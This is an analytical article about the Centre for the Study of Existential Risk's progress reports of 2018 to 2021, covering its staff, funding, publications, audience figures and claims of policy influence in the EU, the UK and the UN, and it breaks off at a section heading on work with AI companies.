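# CSER progress reports on the EA Forum, 2017 to 2021

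## What are the CSER progress reports, and who were they written for?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre within the University of Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, founded it in 2012. Between November 2018 and December 2020, the centre posted five long progress reports on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. In each report, the centre describes roughly four to six months of its own work: the papers its staff published, the officials and companies they met, the people it hired, and the events it held or planned.

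An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. CSER describes its subject as risks "that could lead to civilizational collapse or human extinction", which would also include a collapse from which people later recovered. CSER's staff also use the broader term "global catastrophic risk", which covers very great harm on a world scale whether or not humanity would survive it. All five reports list the same four research areas: biological risks, risks to the global environment, risks from artificial intelligence (AI), and the management of extreme technological risks in general. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* entry includes examples of work in this field, such as finding food substitutes for a world that could no longer grow enough, and studying whether civilisation would recover from a collapse.

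Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and existential risk is one of its main causes. Its organisations post updates on the EA Forum, where readers can comment and vote on each post. The votes add up to a score called karma. Some users' votes count for more than others', so karma roughly indicates approval but doesn't reliably show how many people read a post.

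### The authors, and the posts before 2018

The founders announced the centre in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre for the study of existential risk at Oxford, managed the set-up from 2013, and a donation from Tallinn paid for it. He also wrote the first updates for the Forum, describing progress on founding the centre in August 2013 and announcing new positions and recent hires in October 2015. His last update, in August 2016, was CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which covers the year after the centre secured its grant funding, when it grew from one researcher to eight. Unlike the later reports, it has a section on the centre's funding position and priorities.

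Haydn Belfield posted all five of the periodic reports. He joined CSER in January 2017 as a research associate and academic project manager. He told Forum users that he had previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, and then for a Member of Parliament. He had also argued on the Forum that organisations should keep publishing their thinking after they become established. He wrote that although new groups gain the most from feedback, expert groups have more to teach others.

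CSER posted no periodic report on the Forum in 2017. Belfield's one known post for the centre that year is an advert for a job on policy and AI.

### Five reports on the Forum, and two on CSER's own site

The scores below come from the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page as it stood on 31 January 2026. Readers can still vote and comment, so the figures may change.

| Posted | Period covered | Karma | Comments |
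|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2018 | May to October 2018 | 26 | 2 |
| 1 May 2019 | November 2018 to April 2019 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 September 2019 | April to September 2019 | 14 | 1 |
| 8 April 2020 | October 2019 to January 2020 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 December 2020 | June to September 2020 (title); May to September 2020 (text) | 24 | 0 |

The table has a gap in the spring of 2020. CSER's own website has a report for January to June 2020, but the EA Forum page has no entry for it. Belfield did post the centre's June newsletter there that summer. The December *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) refers to a previous report on January to May 2020, which is probably the website report with the months given differently.

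The reports overlap, so adding up the centre's output from them could count some work twice. Two reports cover January 2020, and according to the December text, two also cover May and June. A paper on the ethics of human extinction seems to appear in the highlights for both October to January and January to June.

The series also began earlier than the Forum posts suggest. CSER's *Six Month Report Nov 2017 May 2018* (2018) has the same form as the later reports and opens with seventeen papers and a book. It is also missing from the Forum's page on the centre. Including this one, seven public reports cover CSER's work almost continuously from November 2017 to September 2020. The website also holds copies of reports that did appear on the Forum, such as CSER's *Six Month Report Nov April 2019* (2019) and CSER's *Four Month Report October 2019* (2020).

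The periodic reports on the Forum stopped after December 2020. The centre's only known post from 2021 is Belfield's October call for short talks at its 2022 conference.

Writers in this community often post the same text on LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI. LessWrong's list of posts from 27 April to 5 May doesn't include the May 2019 report, so it wasn't posted there when it came out. It is uncertain whether Belfield posted any of the other four there.

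The reports drew little response. Together they have 82 karma and 19 comments, and 16 of those comments are on the May 2019 report, so its thread is the only real public discussion the series produced. In an EA Forum list from June 2026, that report still has 10 karma. Among other posts from the same fortnight, a yearly update from Effective Thesis, a project that advises students on research topics, has 54, and an essay on recommender systems has 150. *Latest EA Updates for May 2019* (Nash, 2019), a digest of the movement's news, linked to the report and covered CSER's six months in one line among the news from organisations. The digest received 21 karma.

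This doesn't mean that readers thought badly of the centre. The Forum estimates that each report takes 15 to 17 minutes to read, but most of the text is lists of meetings, names and abstracts, which give readers little to argue with. CSER also had a larger audience for its newsletter, which had 6,394 subscribers in November 2018 and 7,615 two years later.

The timing also suggests that the Forum was a secondary outlet, at least by 2020. Belfield posted both 2019 reports within about a day of the end of the period each covers. The April 2020 report came more than two months late, with a note that staff had written it in February, before much of the disruption from COVID-19, and might not have marked every postponed event. The December report was about as late. It describes the centre's conference of 16 to 19 November 2020 as upcoming, although Belfield posted it two weeks after the conference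 was due to end.

### From board paper to public post

CSER wrote the early reports for its own governors. It opened its November 2018 report by saying that staff had just prepared a six-month report for the Management Board, and added: "This is a public version of that Report." CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from May 2019, begins the same way. In spring 2018 the centre had called the same kind of body its Management Committee. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who was active in the centre's research, chaired the board in 2019.

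The reports were first written for board members, who knew the staff by name and wanted to see what they had been doing, so each workshop gets a date, a leader and a sentence on what came of it. Forum readers need more background, but get only a short paragraph on the centre's purpose. CSER does not describe how the public version differs from the board's, which may have been fuller and included figures that outsiders never saw.

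From September 2019, the reports no longer mention the board. They open with a description of the centre and the three goals that shaped its work: *understanding* (studying existential risk), *impact* (developing "collaborative strategies" to reduce it) and *field-building* (fostering a community of academics, technologists and policy-makers who work on it). The activities were much the same as before, and the 2018 report has the same three ideas in a single sentence, so only the presentation changed. The new opening suited readers who did not already know the centre. It is unclear whether the board still received the same text.

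Both kinds of report differ from the monthly newsletter. The June 2020 newsletter, for instance, briefly describes a front-page story in *The Economist*, a new article on AI ethics and some public appearances by Rees, with a link after each item. It also includes news from partner organisations. A periodic report leaves out partner news and is meant to cover CSER's own work in full.

### The standard parts

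Each report begins with highlights, which are mostly counts. The highlights for May to October 2018 include twelve papers, a special journal issue with fifteen more, five expert workshops and two public lectures.

Policy engagement usually comes next, covering written advice to governments and international bodies, events in Parliament, and private meetings with officials. In the first four reports on the Forum, this section opens with nearly the same paragraph, in which CSER mentions a chance to "reframe the policy debate". CSER grouped industry engagement with policy in 2018, with academic work in May 2019, under its own heading that September, and with policy again in April 2020. It gave the same reason for this work throughout, saying that contact with companies keeps researchers close to the newest technology and may "nudge" firms towards more responsible practices.

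The academic engagement section lists talks, visiting scholars and workshops with other universities. The public engagement section lists broadcasts, articles and exhibitions, then gives figures for the centre's online audience. When CSER introduced its three goals, it assigned impact to the policy and industry sections, and field-building to the academic and public ones. It didn't assign a goal to the publications section, though those plainly serve the third goal, understanding.

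The recruitment sections give a short biography of each newcomer, often with their past posts and planned topic. The events sections cover both past and planned events. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, from April 2020, puts its plans before its review of past months. Each report ends with publications, which take up much of its length because CSER copied many papers' abstracts in full. This section is the most useful for a reader who wants to know what the centre was thinking about rather than whom it was meeting.

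### What the reports leave out

CSER wrote the reports for people whose support it needed, first its board and then a wider public, and it chose which figures to include. The audience numbers in the December 2020 report are a small example. CSER introduced them by saying "We're reaching more and more people with our research". Its Twitter and Facebook followers and newsletter subscribers had increased, but visitors to its website had fallen by almost a quarter, from 12,202 over two months in the April report to 9,347 over two months in the December one. Comparison with the earlier reports is harder because CSER counted visitors since August 2017 in one of them and over 90 days in the next.

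The reports contain little financial information. They often name the funder of a new post and the length of the contract, but they include no budget and no costs for individual pieces of work. In April 2020, CSER announced that a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, along with matching donations and other grants, would let it continue and expand its research until 2024, but it gave no sums.

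Before the 2015 British election, Belfield had himself put a long list of an outsider's questions to the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group in the effective altruism movement. He asked how many people worked there, who its next hires would be, how many readers its most popular work had reached, and over what timescale it hoped to influence policy. He also asked how much more funding it could use, and what it would do with another £2,000, £10,000 or £20,000. CSER's reports give some information about people and readers, but almost none about the use of extra money, which matters most to a donor.

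CSER also described hardly any failures in the five reports, apart from events that the pandemic postponed. It did not go back over its earlier plans to mark which it had carried out, so a reader has to compare the reports to find out. According to later reports, it carried out most of them. Of four books promised for early 2019, one was out by May and two more by September. The fourth, a volume on law and the Fukushima disaster, is missing from both the highlights and the upcoming events in the September report. In November 2018 CSER also expected to hold a workshop on generality and intelligence in the spring and a symposium on biological extinction in the summer. By May 2019 it had moved the workshop to the summer and the symposium to "Summer/Autumn". In September it listed neither among its past or planned events, and it gave no explanation.

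## How did the centre's staff, money and research change?

CSER grew quickly once it could pay researchers. By August 2016 it had eight, working on subjects ranging from decision theory for advanced AI to population ethics and disaster law. Its administration did not keep up, and in his update that summer Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the centre as "heavily ops-constrained". It had too few people to manage projects, handle communications and raise money, and most of its grants did not allow it to hire more. CSER had enough money for most of its plans until mid-2018, but without new grants its funding would end in September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore put raising money for the years after 2018 ahead of further growth.

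### From project grants to five-year funding

Private sponsors had funded the centre in its early days. In a funding update from that time, CSER reported that its bid for a European Research Council grant had failed in the final round, and that donors would pay for the coming year's workshops, grant-writing and publicity. The Templeton World Charity Foundation then gave it a research grant. The foundation's page on the grant, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, gives an end date of 30 September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the centre's money to run out that same month, so the grant probably paid for a good share of the first eight researchers.

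The centre continued without any visible break after the Templeton grant's listed end date. In its November 2018 report, CSER mentioned "continued success in fundraising" but named no donors or sums. It had just hired Luke Kemp, who had a background in climate negotiations, for one strand of the Templeton project, so work under that name was still going on.

The longer-term answer was the five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that funds research at Cambridge. CSER's *Fundraising Success*, the announcement of this money, thanks ten funders by name and describes a shift from a "start-up" research group to an established part of the university. Most new jobs still had fixed terms and belonged to particular projects. In September 2019, CSER listed three new research posts with their funders:

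- The Isaac Newton Trust paid for a post on global justice until 2023.
- The Grantham Foundation paid for 36 months of work on population and the environment.
- Templeton paid most of the cost of a 12-month post on responsible innovation.

The reports are sometimes vague about who funded new posts. Lauren Holt, a zoologist, joined in 2018 to work on a "Schmidt Sciences project" about chronic disease, and the name presumably refers to the funder. In April 2020, CSER (2020) announced up to four posts funded by a grant lasting until August 2024, but did not name the grant.

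The sums have to come from other sources. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the foundation gave $1,606,435 for a second project, which ran from December 2019 to November 2022, or about $535,000 a year. The centre had also received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to its EA Forum page. These amounts can't be added up to a budget without a figure for the Isaac Newton Trust grant. For comparison, the centre's sister institute in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), began with £10 million over ten years.

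CSER described its needs more openly in 2016 than in any of the later reports. Besides mentioning the missing operations staff, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that unrestricted money could fund a workshop at short notice, a contribution that would help win a larger grant, a talented researcher who became available, or a promising PhD student. He did not estimate what these would cost.

### Who joined the centre

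Haydn Belfield filled one of the management gaps when he arrived in January 2017. The next hire of this kind in the reports was Clare Arnstein, who moved from the Vice-Chancellor's office in late 2018 to become research project administrator. CSER announced her alongside two postdoctoral researchers, Kemp and Holt, and an academic programme manager. By the following year, the programme manager was Simon Beard, a philosopher. He had worked at the centre since April 2016, according to the University of Cambridge's impact case study on CSER for the 2021 national assessment of research, so filling the post may not have added anyone to the staff.

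In May 2019, CSER (2019) introduced two more researchers. Ellen Quigley worked on the investment policies of large institutions, and a centre at Cambridge's business school paid part of her salary. Jess Whittlestone worked on AI ethics and policy and kept her post at CFI.

The centre's leadership changed in April 2019, but the reports did not mention it until that September. Catherine Rhodes, a specialist in biotechnology governance who had joined in 2016, became Executive Director and took charge of research and operations. Ó hÉigeartaigh became Co-Director and led a joint programme with CFI on the future of AI. Rhodes also led the centre's work with a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College, so the two directors roughly divided its two largest technological subjects between them.

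That summer CSER took its first four interns. It later described what came of the internships, which it rarely did for its other activities. Ross Gruetzemacher co-wrote two papers with the centre's researchers. Amritha Jayanti wrote a report on gaps in accountability for autonomous weapons and then got a position at Harvard. Nathaniel Cooke worked on Kemp's database of the rise and fall of civilisations, and Siebe Rozendal wrote a report on the main uncertainties about global catastrophic risk.

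CSER also reported five hires in September 2019, two of them part-time assistants for Quigley, and four more in April 2020. Three of those four joined Templeton's new project, where Lara Mani studied how to communicate global risk, Clarissa Rios Rojas worked on public policy, and Catherine Richards assisted Martin Rees part-time. The fourth, computer scientist John Burden, was due to start in July. The centre also said it would look for more administrative help "as soon as we are able", so the shortage of 2016 had continued.

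In December 2020, CSER (2020) welcomed six researchers:

- Freya Jephcott, on how well health systems detect and respond to epidemics
- John Burden, on measuring the capability and generality of AI systems
- Tom Hobson, on the military use of new technologies, especially biological ones
- Matthijs Maas, on the governance of AI and other extreme technological risks
- Alex McLaughlin, on global justice and existential risk
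- Jess Whittlestone, on AI ethics and policy

Two of these people had already appeared in earlier reports, Burden in April and Whittlestone in May 2019. Whittlestone's move from CFI to a senior post at CSER was a real change, but adding up the announcements would count her twice. CSER's website report for January to June 2020 also mentions five recruits, some or all of whom may be in the reports on either side of it. The announcements from November 2018 to December 2020 add up to 26 hires, but only 18 to 24 different people. This range doesn't measure the growth in staff, because people on fixed contracts also left. Adrian Currie went to a lectureship at Exeter in 2018, and Tatsuya Amano to a fellowship in Queensland soon afterwards. None of these reports gives the total number of staff.

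### How much the centre published

The table shows the number of papers and other publications that CSER gave in the highlights of each report.

| Period covered | Papers | Other publications |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2018 | 12 | Special issue of 15 papers |
| November 2018 to April 2019 | 7 | One book, special issue of 10 papers |
| April to September 2019 | 7 | Two books, one policy report |
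| October 2019 to January 2020 | 6 | Six policy reports |
| January to June 2020 | 7 | Two reports |
| May to September 2020 | 9 | Four evidence submissions, two policy briefs |

This is between one and two papers a month, with no clear rise as the staff grew. The rate was similar in 2022, when the centre had 24 publications, according to *University of Cambridge* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's page about its grant to the centre.

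However, CSER changed what it counted between reports. The seven "academic papers" of September 2019 include two book chapters, an unpublished working paper and a book review. From 2020 it counted peer-reviewed papers separately from policy reports, so the six papers of that year may represent more work than the seven of the year before. Each publication also counts equally, however much CSER contributed to it. One of the twelve papers from 2018, a study of high-yield farming in *Nature Sustainability*, has 28 authors, including Amano. Partha Dasgupta wrote one of the two books of 2019 and edited the other with two colleagues. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the comments on the May report that the centre's grants did not support Dasgupta's work.

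The special issues would inflate a count of papers the most. The 2018 issue, in *Futures*, has fifteen papers, but only three are by the centre's own researchers. Currie edited it, and many of the papers began as talks at CSER's 2016 conference, so it is better evidence of the centre's work in building a field than of its research. It may also have helped with recruitment. Maas and Natalie Jones each co-wrote one of the other twelve papers, and Jones became a research associate in October 2019.

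Some events also appear in more than one report. A meeting on ethics in mathematics and a workshop on trust in AI development, both held in the first week of April 2019, are in the May and September reports. Rhodes's talk at a Cambridge symposium on trust and technology is in the September report and the next one. The university's case study is therefore a safer source for totals than the sum of the reports. It gives two international conferences, over 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors for the centre's whole history up to the assessment.

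### What the research was about

The nine papers in the highlights for May to September 2020 give an idea of the mix. CSER (2020) listed them by topic on its website, and they can be sorted as follows:

| Subject | Papers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | Cooperation between cultures on AI governance; AI ethics in a crisis; two papers on AI safety |
| Environment and food | 3 | Fossil fuel divestment at Cambridge; measuring sustainability; famine |
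| Biology | 1 | Emerging issues in bioengineering |
| Methods | 1 | How to assess existential risk |
| Ethics | 0 | None, unless the paper on AI ethics in a crisis belongs here |

AI did not always come first, as it does in this list. Of the six peer-reviewed papers in the April 2020 report, only one was about AI. Two were about methods, and one was about the ethics of human extinction. The other two were a study of Japan's help for people in debt after the 2011 tsunami and a mathematical model of the Western Roman Empire, which linked the size of its army, its territory and the debasement of its coins. Each period had so few papers that the balance between subjects depended heavily on who happened to finish one.

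Much of the centre's AI safety research was about whether the field was studying the right things. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a 2019 workshop paper by José Hernández-Orallo and three colleagues, two of them from CSER, criticised existing research for usually covering one safety problem in one kind of AI. An example is whether people can interrupt a system that uses reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. The paper surveyed features of AI systems that might matter for safety, including their internal workings and how they and their surroundings affect each other. CSER noted that the paper was shortlisted for a prize, at a workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the four authors, helped to organise.

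A paper from 2020 tested the complaint with data. It divided AI paradigms into artefacts, meaning kinds of system, and techniques, meaning ways of building them. The team used research and media documents from a large AI archive to see how safety research was spread across these categories. They found that safety research was "heavily weighted towards certain research paradigms" and did too little to anticipate future systems. Document counts can't show whether researchers were wrong to concentrate their effort this way. The concentration would be a serious weakness only if the most powerful later systems came from other paradigms.

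The other safety paper in the same report proposed measuring an AI system's generality, capability and control as matters of degree, instead of drawing a sharp line between "narrow" and "general" AI. It worked out the measures for some simple agents in a toy setting, which showed that they can be defined but did not show that they would work on real systems.

One methods paper reviewed how researchers estimate the probability of existential catastrophes. It concluded that no method was best for every purpose, and that people in the centre's field often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better ones existed. Another described a bibliography that volunteers and a machine-learning program keep up to date. In its first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts for it.

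A report on the drivers of global catastrophic risk found that the field had made too little progress towards a shared method. It proposed a committed funder as the remedy and described the Global Challenges Foundation as uniquely well placed to fill that role. The foundation had commissioned the report, which is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation, though not necessarily about the finding.

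### How to read the audience figures

CSER counted website visitors over periods of different lengths, so the table converts all five figures to monthly rates. Without this conversion, visitor numbers could seem to fall by a third across the last four figures, from 14,000 to 9,347.

| Report | Visitors as reported | Visitors per month | Twitter followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 53,726 since August 2017 | About 3,600 | 5,184 |
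| May 2019 | 14,000 in 90 days | About 4,700 | 6,343 |
| September 2019 | 11,243 in two months | About 5,600 | 7,842 |
| April 2020 | 12,202 in two months | About 6,100 | 8,542 |
| December 2020 | 9,347 in two months | About 4,700 | 10,450 |

The rate rose until early 2020 and then fell back to its spring 2019 level. Some of the drop might be seasonal, if the last figure covers the summer. But the September 2019 figure probably covers the summer too, and the last figure is still 17% below it.

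Twitter followers doubled over the same two years. A follower count carries over from one period to the next, while website visitors are counted afresh each period, so followers can increase even if nobody reads more than before. The centre could reach more people by the end, but there's little sign that more of them were visiting its website.

### The centre after the reports

By 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director. In May of that year, CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University who had studied state secrecy and population control, would succeed him in July. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had recommended a grant of $1 million, and said its support allowed the centre to fund the post for five years. CSER and CFI also became part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in Cambridge.

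Connelly stayed for about a year and a half before returning to Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the advert for a replacement, offered one year initially. It's unclear why the term was so short, since there had been money for a five-year post. A permanent directorship would depend on the success of a new master's course in global risk and resilience. The advert also asked for someone to help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", five years after CSER had called itself established there.

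The shortage of operations staff had eased by then. A staff list from around the start of 2025 includes a deputy director, a centre co-ordinator, a postgraduate co-ordinator and administrators for events and communications. CSER still employed several researchers named in the reports, including Mani, Hobson and Jephcott.

S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war and security, became director in March 2025. Amadae had earlier written a chapter on AI and nuclear weapons with CSER's Shahar Avin, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The chapter is one of the seven papers in the September 2019 report.

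The first master's students arrived in October 2025, and the University of Cambridge now also offers a PhD at the centre. Teaching gives CSER income and a place in the university that don't depend on winning research grants. Amadae was still director in May 2026, although the post had been advertised for a single year. That month the centre and Helsinki launched a free textbook and online course on nuclear weapons, which the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes as a guide for citizens. Nuclear weapons were not among the four research areas that CSER had listed in every report.

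## What influence on governments and AI companies did the reports claim, and does it stand up?

Influence is harder to measure than numbers of papers or staff, because it depends on what other people did as a result of the centre's work, and CSER usually described only its own part. The policy sections of its reports mix attending meetings, submitting advice, getting noticed, and changing decisions. The table sorts the main cases by the furthest of these stages that the evidence supports.

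| Case | What CSER's researchers did | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2019 | One-day workshop | Meeting |
| UK evidence on military AI and a new research agency, 2020 | Written submissions | Advice |
| EU white paper on AI, 2020 | Written submission | Advice |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Written submission | Advice, with some matching changes in the final text |
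| UN panel on digital cooperation, 2019 | Written submission with FHI | Notice |
| House of Commons inquiry on AI, 2016 | Written and spoken evidence | Notice, and possibly a changed recommendation |

CSER's highlights sometimes make an activity sound further along than it was. In April 2020, CSER listed "engagement of decision-makers" at Google, the AI company DeepMind, the Singapore government and the UK Ministry of Defence's think-tank, among others. According to the report's details, Belfield took part in a Google event on machine learning, and four researchers presented at the think-tank's annual conference. The policy and industry section has no entry for DeepMind or the Singapore government.

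### The EU ethics guidelines

CSER made its boldest claim about the European Union. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write voluntary ethics guidelines for companies, and then policy recommendations. The group published draft guidelines that December and took comments until 1 February 2019. Belfield and Shahar Avin sent a response.

The progress reports attributed most of CSER's influence on governments and AI companies to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report with Avin as joint lead author. In it, about 26 experts from universities and companies examined how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI over the following five years, and how to prevent it. CSER said that by November 2018 Avin had presented this work to the UK Cabinet Office, a US national laboratory and the Dutch embassy.

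Avin and Belfield, in *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, argued that robustness and safety work best as separate requirements. Robustness meant that a system could cope with errors and attacks, and safety that it would not harm users, resources or the environment. They compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was both reliable and safe. They also suggested about fifteen methods for the group to add to its list, including:

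- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will work as intended
- security features in AI chips, for example to prevent copying or restrict access
- red teaming, in which security experts deliberately attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses
- confidential reporting of vulnerabilities, so that developers can fix them before they become public
- risk assessment before researchers publish sensitive work
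- protection for whistleblowers

Some of this was already in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The draft listed robustness and safety separately among its ten requirements, so on that point Avin and Belfield were defending the existing text. The draft also covered resilience to attack, suggested adversarial tests and "bounty hunting", which normally means paying outsiders to find faults, and included a question for developers about whether employees or third parties could report vulnerabilities. It did not include formal verification, secure chips or whistleblowing among its methods.

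The group published its final guidelines in April 2019, and they give CSER's claim mixed support. The group merged robustness and safety into one requirement, against the submission's advice. But in the passage on testing, it expanded the draft's brief mention of adversarial tests to include red teams that try to "break" a system and rewards for outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses. It also called for protecting whistleblowers. These changes match the submission and are the best textual evidence for CSER's claim.

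They are still weak evidence of influence. The consultation drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Red teaming was common practice in computer security, as Avin and Belfield themselves pointed out, so anyone with a background in that field could have suggested it. We can't tell from the texts alone which comment, if any, persuaded the group.

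CSER's wording also changed over time. In May 2019, CSER wrote that the advice "helped influence" the guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". The claim about behaviour was premature, because the guidelines were less than a month old and the expert group did not start its pilot of the accompanying checklist for companies until 26 June, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. In September, CSER wrote more carefully that the guidelines "reflected" the advice and were "likely" to affect companies and policy, but it still listed "influencing the EU AI ethics guidelines" among that report's highlights. The guidelines do reflect part of the advice, and it is plausible that the advice influenced them, but nobody has shown that it did.

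Avin and Belfield's submission concentrated on security and misuse and said less about long-term concerns, the subject closest to CSER's purpose. The expert group disagreed about how seriously to take such concerns, which included a general AI that repeatedly improves itself and stops sharing human values, and had specifically asked for comments on this. In the final guidelines, the group kept a short passage on these concerns but moved the examples to a footnote, where it added that many people thought them unrealistic.

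### Independent testing and the EU AI Act

The EU soon moved from voluntary guidelines towards law. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission proposed mandatory "conformity assessments" to check that high-risk AI systems meet legal requirements before they go on the market. CSER's researchers supported its proposal that independent testing centres carry out these assessments. In its June 2020 newsletter, CSER said the researchers' main recommendation was to keep this framework and "not water it down". They defended the framework on technical, policy, practical and ethical grounds, and suggested some extensions.

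This kind of influence is especially hard to detect because success would mean that the text stayed the same, though failure is easier to see. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, kept mandatory conformity assessments for high-risk systems but not most of the independence that CSER's researchers had defended. Most providers of systems on its high-risk list, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring, can assess themselves. An independent body has to be involved for some biometric systems, and for AI in products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval.

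They may still have helped to prevent a weaker law. CSER posted an extract from a *Science|Business* article that described researchers and industry as "battling for influence" over EU policy. Belfield was one of the people interviewed. After the Commission published its proposed regulation in 2021, researchers from CSER, CFI and a university in Valencia sent more detailed comments. CSER's page about this feedback lists requests to make it easier to add new high-risk systems and to include wider harms to society in the assessments. Without evidence from the negotiations, it's impossible to know whether any of this countered pressure from industry.

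The Act's effect on companies is also uncertain. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed uses to December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, companies would have been subject to these rules for only four months by December 2026.

CSER didn't exaggerate this case in its reports. In December 2020 it listed the response to the white paper only as one of four written evidence submissions.

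### Advice to the UK government

CSER's meeting with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on AI, is a good example of one with no known result. In May 2019, CSER wrote that its researchers had "advised" the body, and that such contact keeps research papers from going unused. The September report adds that Avin, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone took part in a one-day workshop on subjects including foresight, targeting and misinformation. CSER did not name any decision or publication that resulted.

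The 2020 submissions were more specific, which makes them easier to check. One was about the risk that armed forces would buy AI systems "prematurely", before they were safe and secure. CSER summarised its four recommendations:

- Assess systemic risks better when buying defence systems.
- Make it clear which senior officials are responsible for errors, so that they have a reason to reduce them.
- Keep purchasing standards flexible, because international standards for autonomous systems might change.
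- Update the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons to bring the UK into line with its allies.

The last of these happened slowly, if at all. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems was still asking the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

Another submission was about a proposed British version of ARPA, the US agency that funded ambitious research for the military. The researchers recommended that the new agency focus on high-impact risks and on global leadership in emerging technologies, and gave advice on choosing projects, testing them and hiring staff. The government created the agency, as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but had announced the plan before CSER made its submission. The agency later funded a programme on AI safety, which fits the advice, but this happened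 several years later and involved many other people.

### Who founded the parliamentary group?

CSER also had access to Parliament through the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers concerned with long-term risks. CSER's researchers often spoke at its events. In 2018 Avin appeared at an event on making AI safe with Nick Bostrom, the director of FHI, and two CSER researchers spoke at another on failures of the electricity supply. Later events covered pandemics, drone warfare and removing carbon dioxide from the air. In January 2020 Catherine Rhodes and the former defence secretary Des Browne, who was based part-time at CSER, spoke at a closed biosecurity briefing for parliamentarians.

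CSER gave two accounts of who founded the APPG for Future Generations. In its November 2018 and May 2019 reports, it wrote that Cambridge students mentored by its researchers had set the group up, but a picture caption in the April 2020 report refers to "the APPG for Future Generations CSER founded". The earlier account is probably the better one, because it is more specific and CSER gave it twice. Mentoring the founders is a real contribution, but the caption gives CSER credit that the earlier reports gave to the students.

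The same caption describes a campaign for a Future Generations Bill as "based on CSER research" and enabled by the APPG, but the effort was wider than that. According to CSER's list of events, the campaign Today For Tomorrow, backed by the Big Issue Group, organised the launch in February 2020 with the APPG and the office of Lord Bird, the peer behind the bill. The APPG had advised on the drafting. The research may include a 2018 paper by Natalie Jones and two co-authors on how British policy-making represents future generations. It appeared in CSER's special issue before Jones joined the centre. The bill did not become law.

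The APPG gave CSER regular access to parliamentarians, and by April 2020 the group had its own funding for the next year and had launched an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy-making. This is stronger evidence of influence than a single meeting, because the group could keep working without CSER arranging each contact, but it doesn't show that an MP or minister changed a decision.

### The UN panel on digital cooperation

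The advice to the UN was more ambitious than the advice to the EU. The Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired, invited submissions in October 2018. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, in *CSER and FHI advice to UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, proposed an international system for governing AI. It could include:

- a coordinator for the many separate rules on AI, on the model of the UN Environment Programme
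- an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, which would measure and forecast progress and publish assessments every three years
- a UN research organisation, which would draw on pooled government money to build AI in the public interest and study how to improve it safely

They also discussed long-term risks directly, warning that an AI that performed as well as an average person across most tasks could cause catastrophic damage if its values did not match those of wider society. Three of the seven authors worked at FHI, so CSER shares the credit for whatever the advice achieved.

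CSER reported that the advice was one of five submissions, out of over 150, that the panel chose to highlight at a "virtual town hall". Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier given the figures as six out of 108. The higher total is probably right, since the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy, puts the number of written submissions at 167. By either count, the panel highlighted a small share of submissions, so it clearly noticed the advice. But one presentation was a small part of the panel's 125 engagement activities, which included ten public town halls.

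CSER was suitably cautious in writing that the advice "may influence" policy-makers and help set the agenda. In its final report of June 2019, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (2019) supported AI whose decisions humans can explain and remain accountable for. It also opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. Kemp and colleagues had raised transparency and human oversight too, but the panel described its position as part of an "emerging global consensus" and was also supporting the Secretary-General's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its three models for future governance covered digital cooperation in general, and none was a UN body for AI.

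In February 2025 the UN was consulting on a scientific panel for AI, according to Global Partners Digital's *GPD and ECNL share recommendations on set-up of new UN AI Initiatives* (2025), and the General Assembly established the panel that August. It resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on AI proposed in the 2019 advice. But the idea didn't start with Kemp and colleagues, whose submission welcomed an international panel that Canada and France were already planning.

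### Work with AI companies

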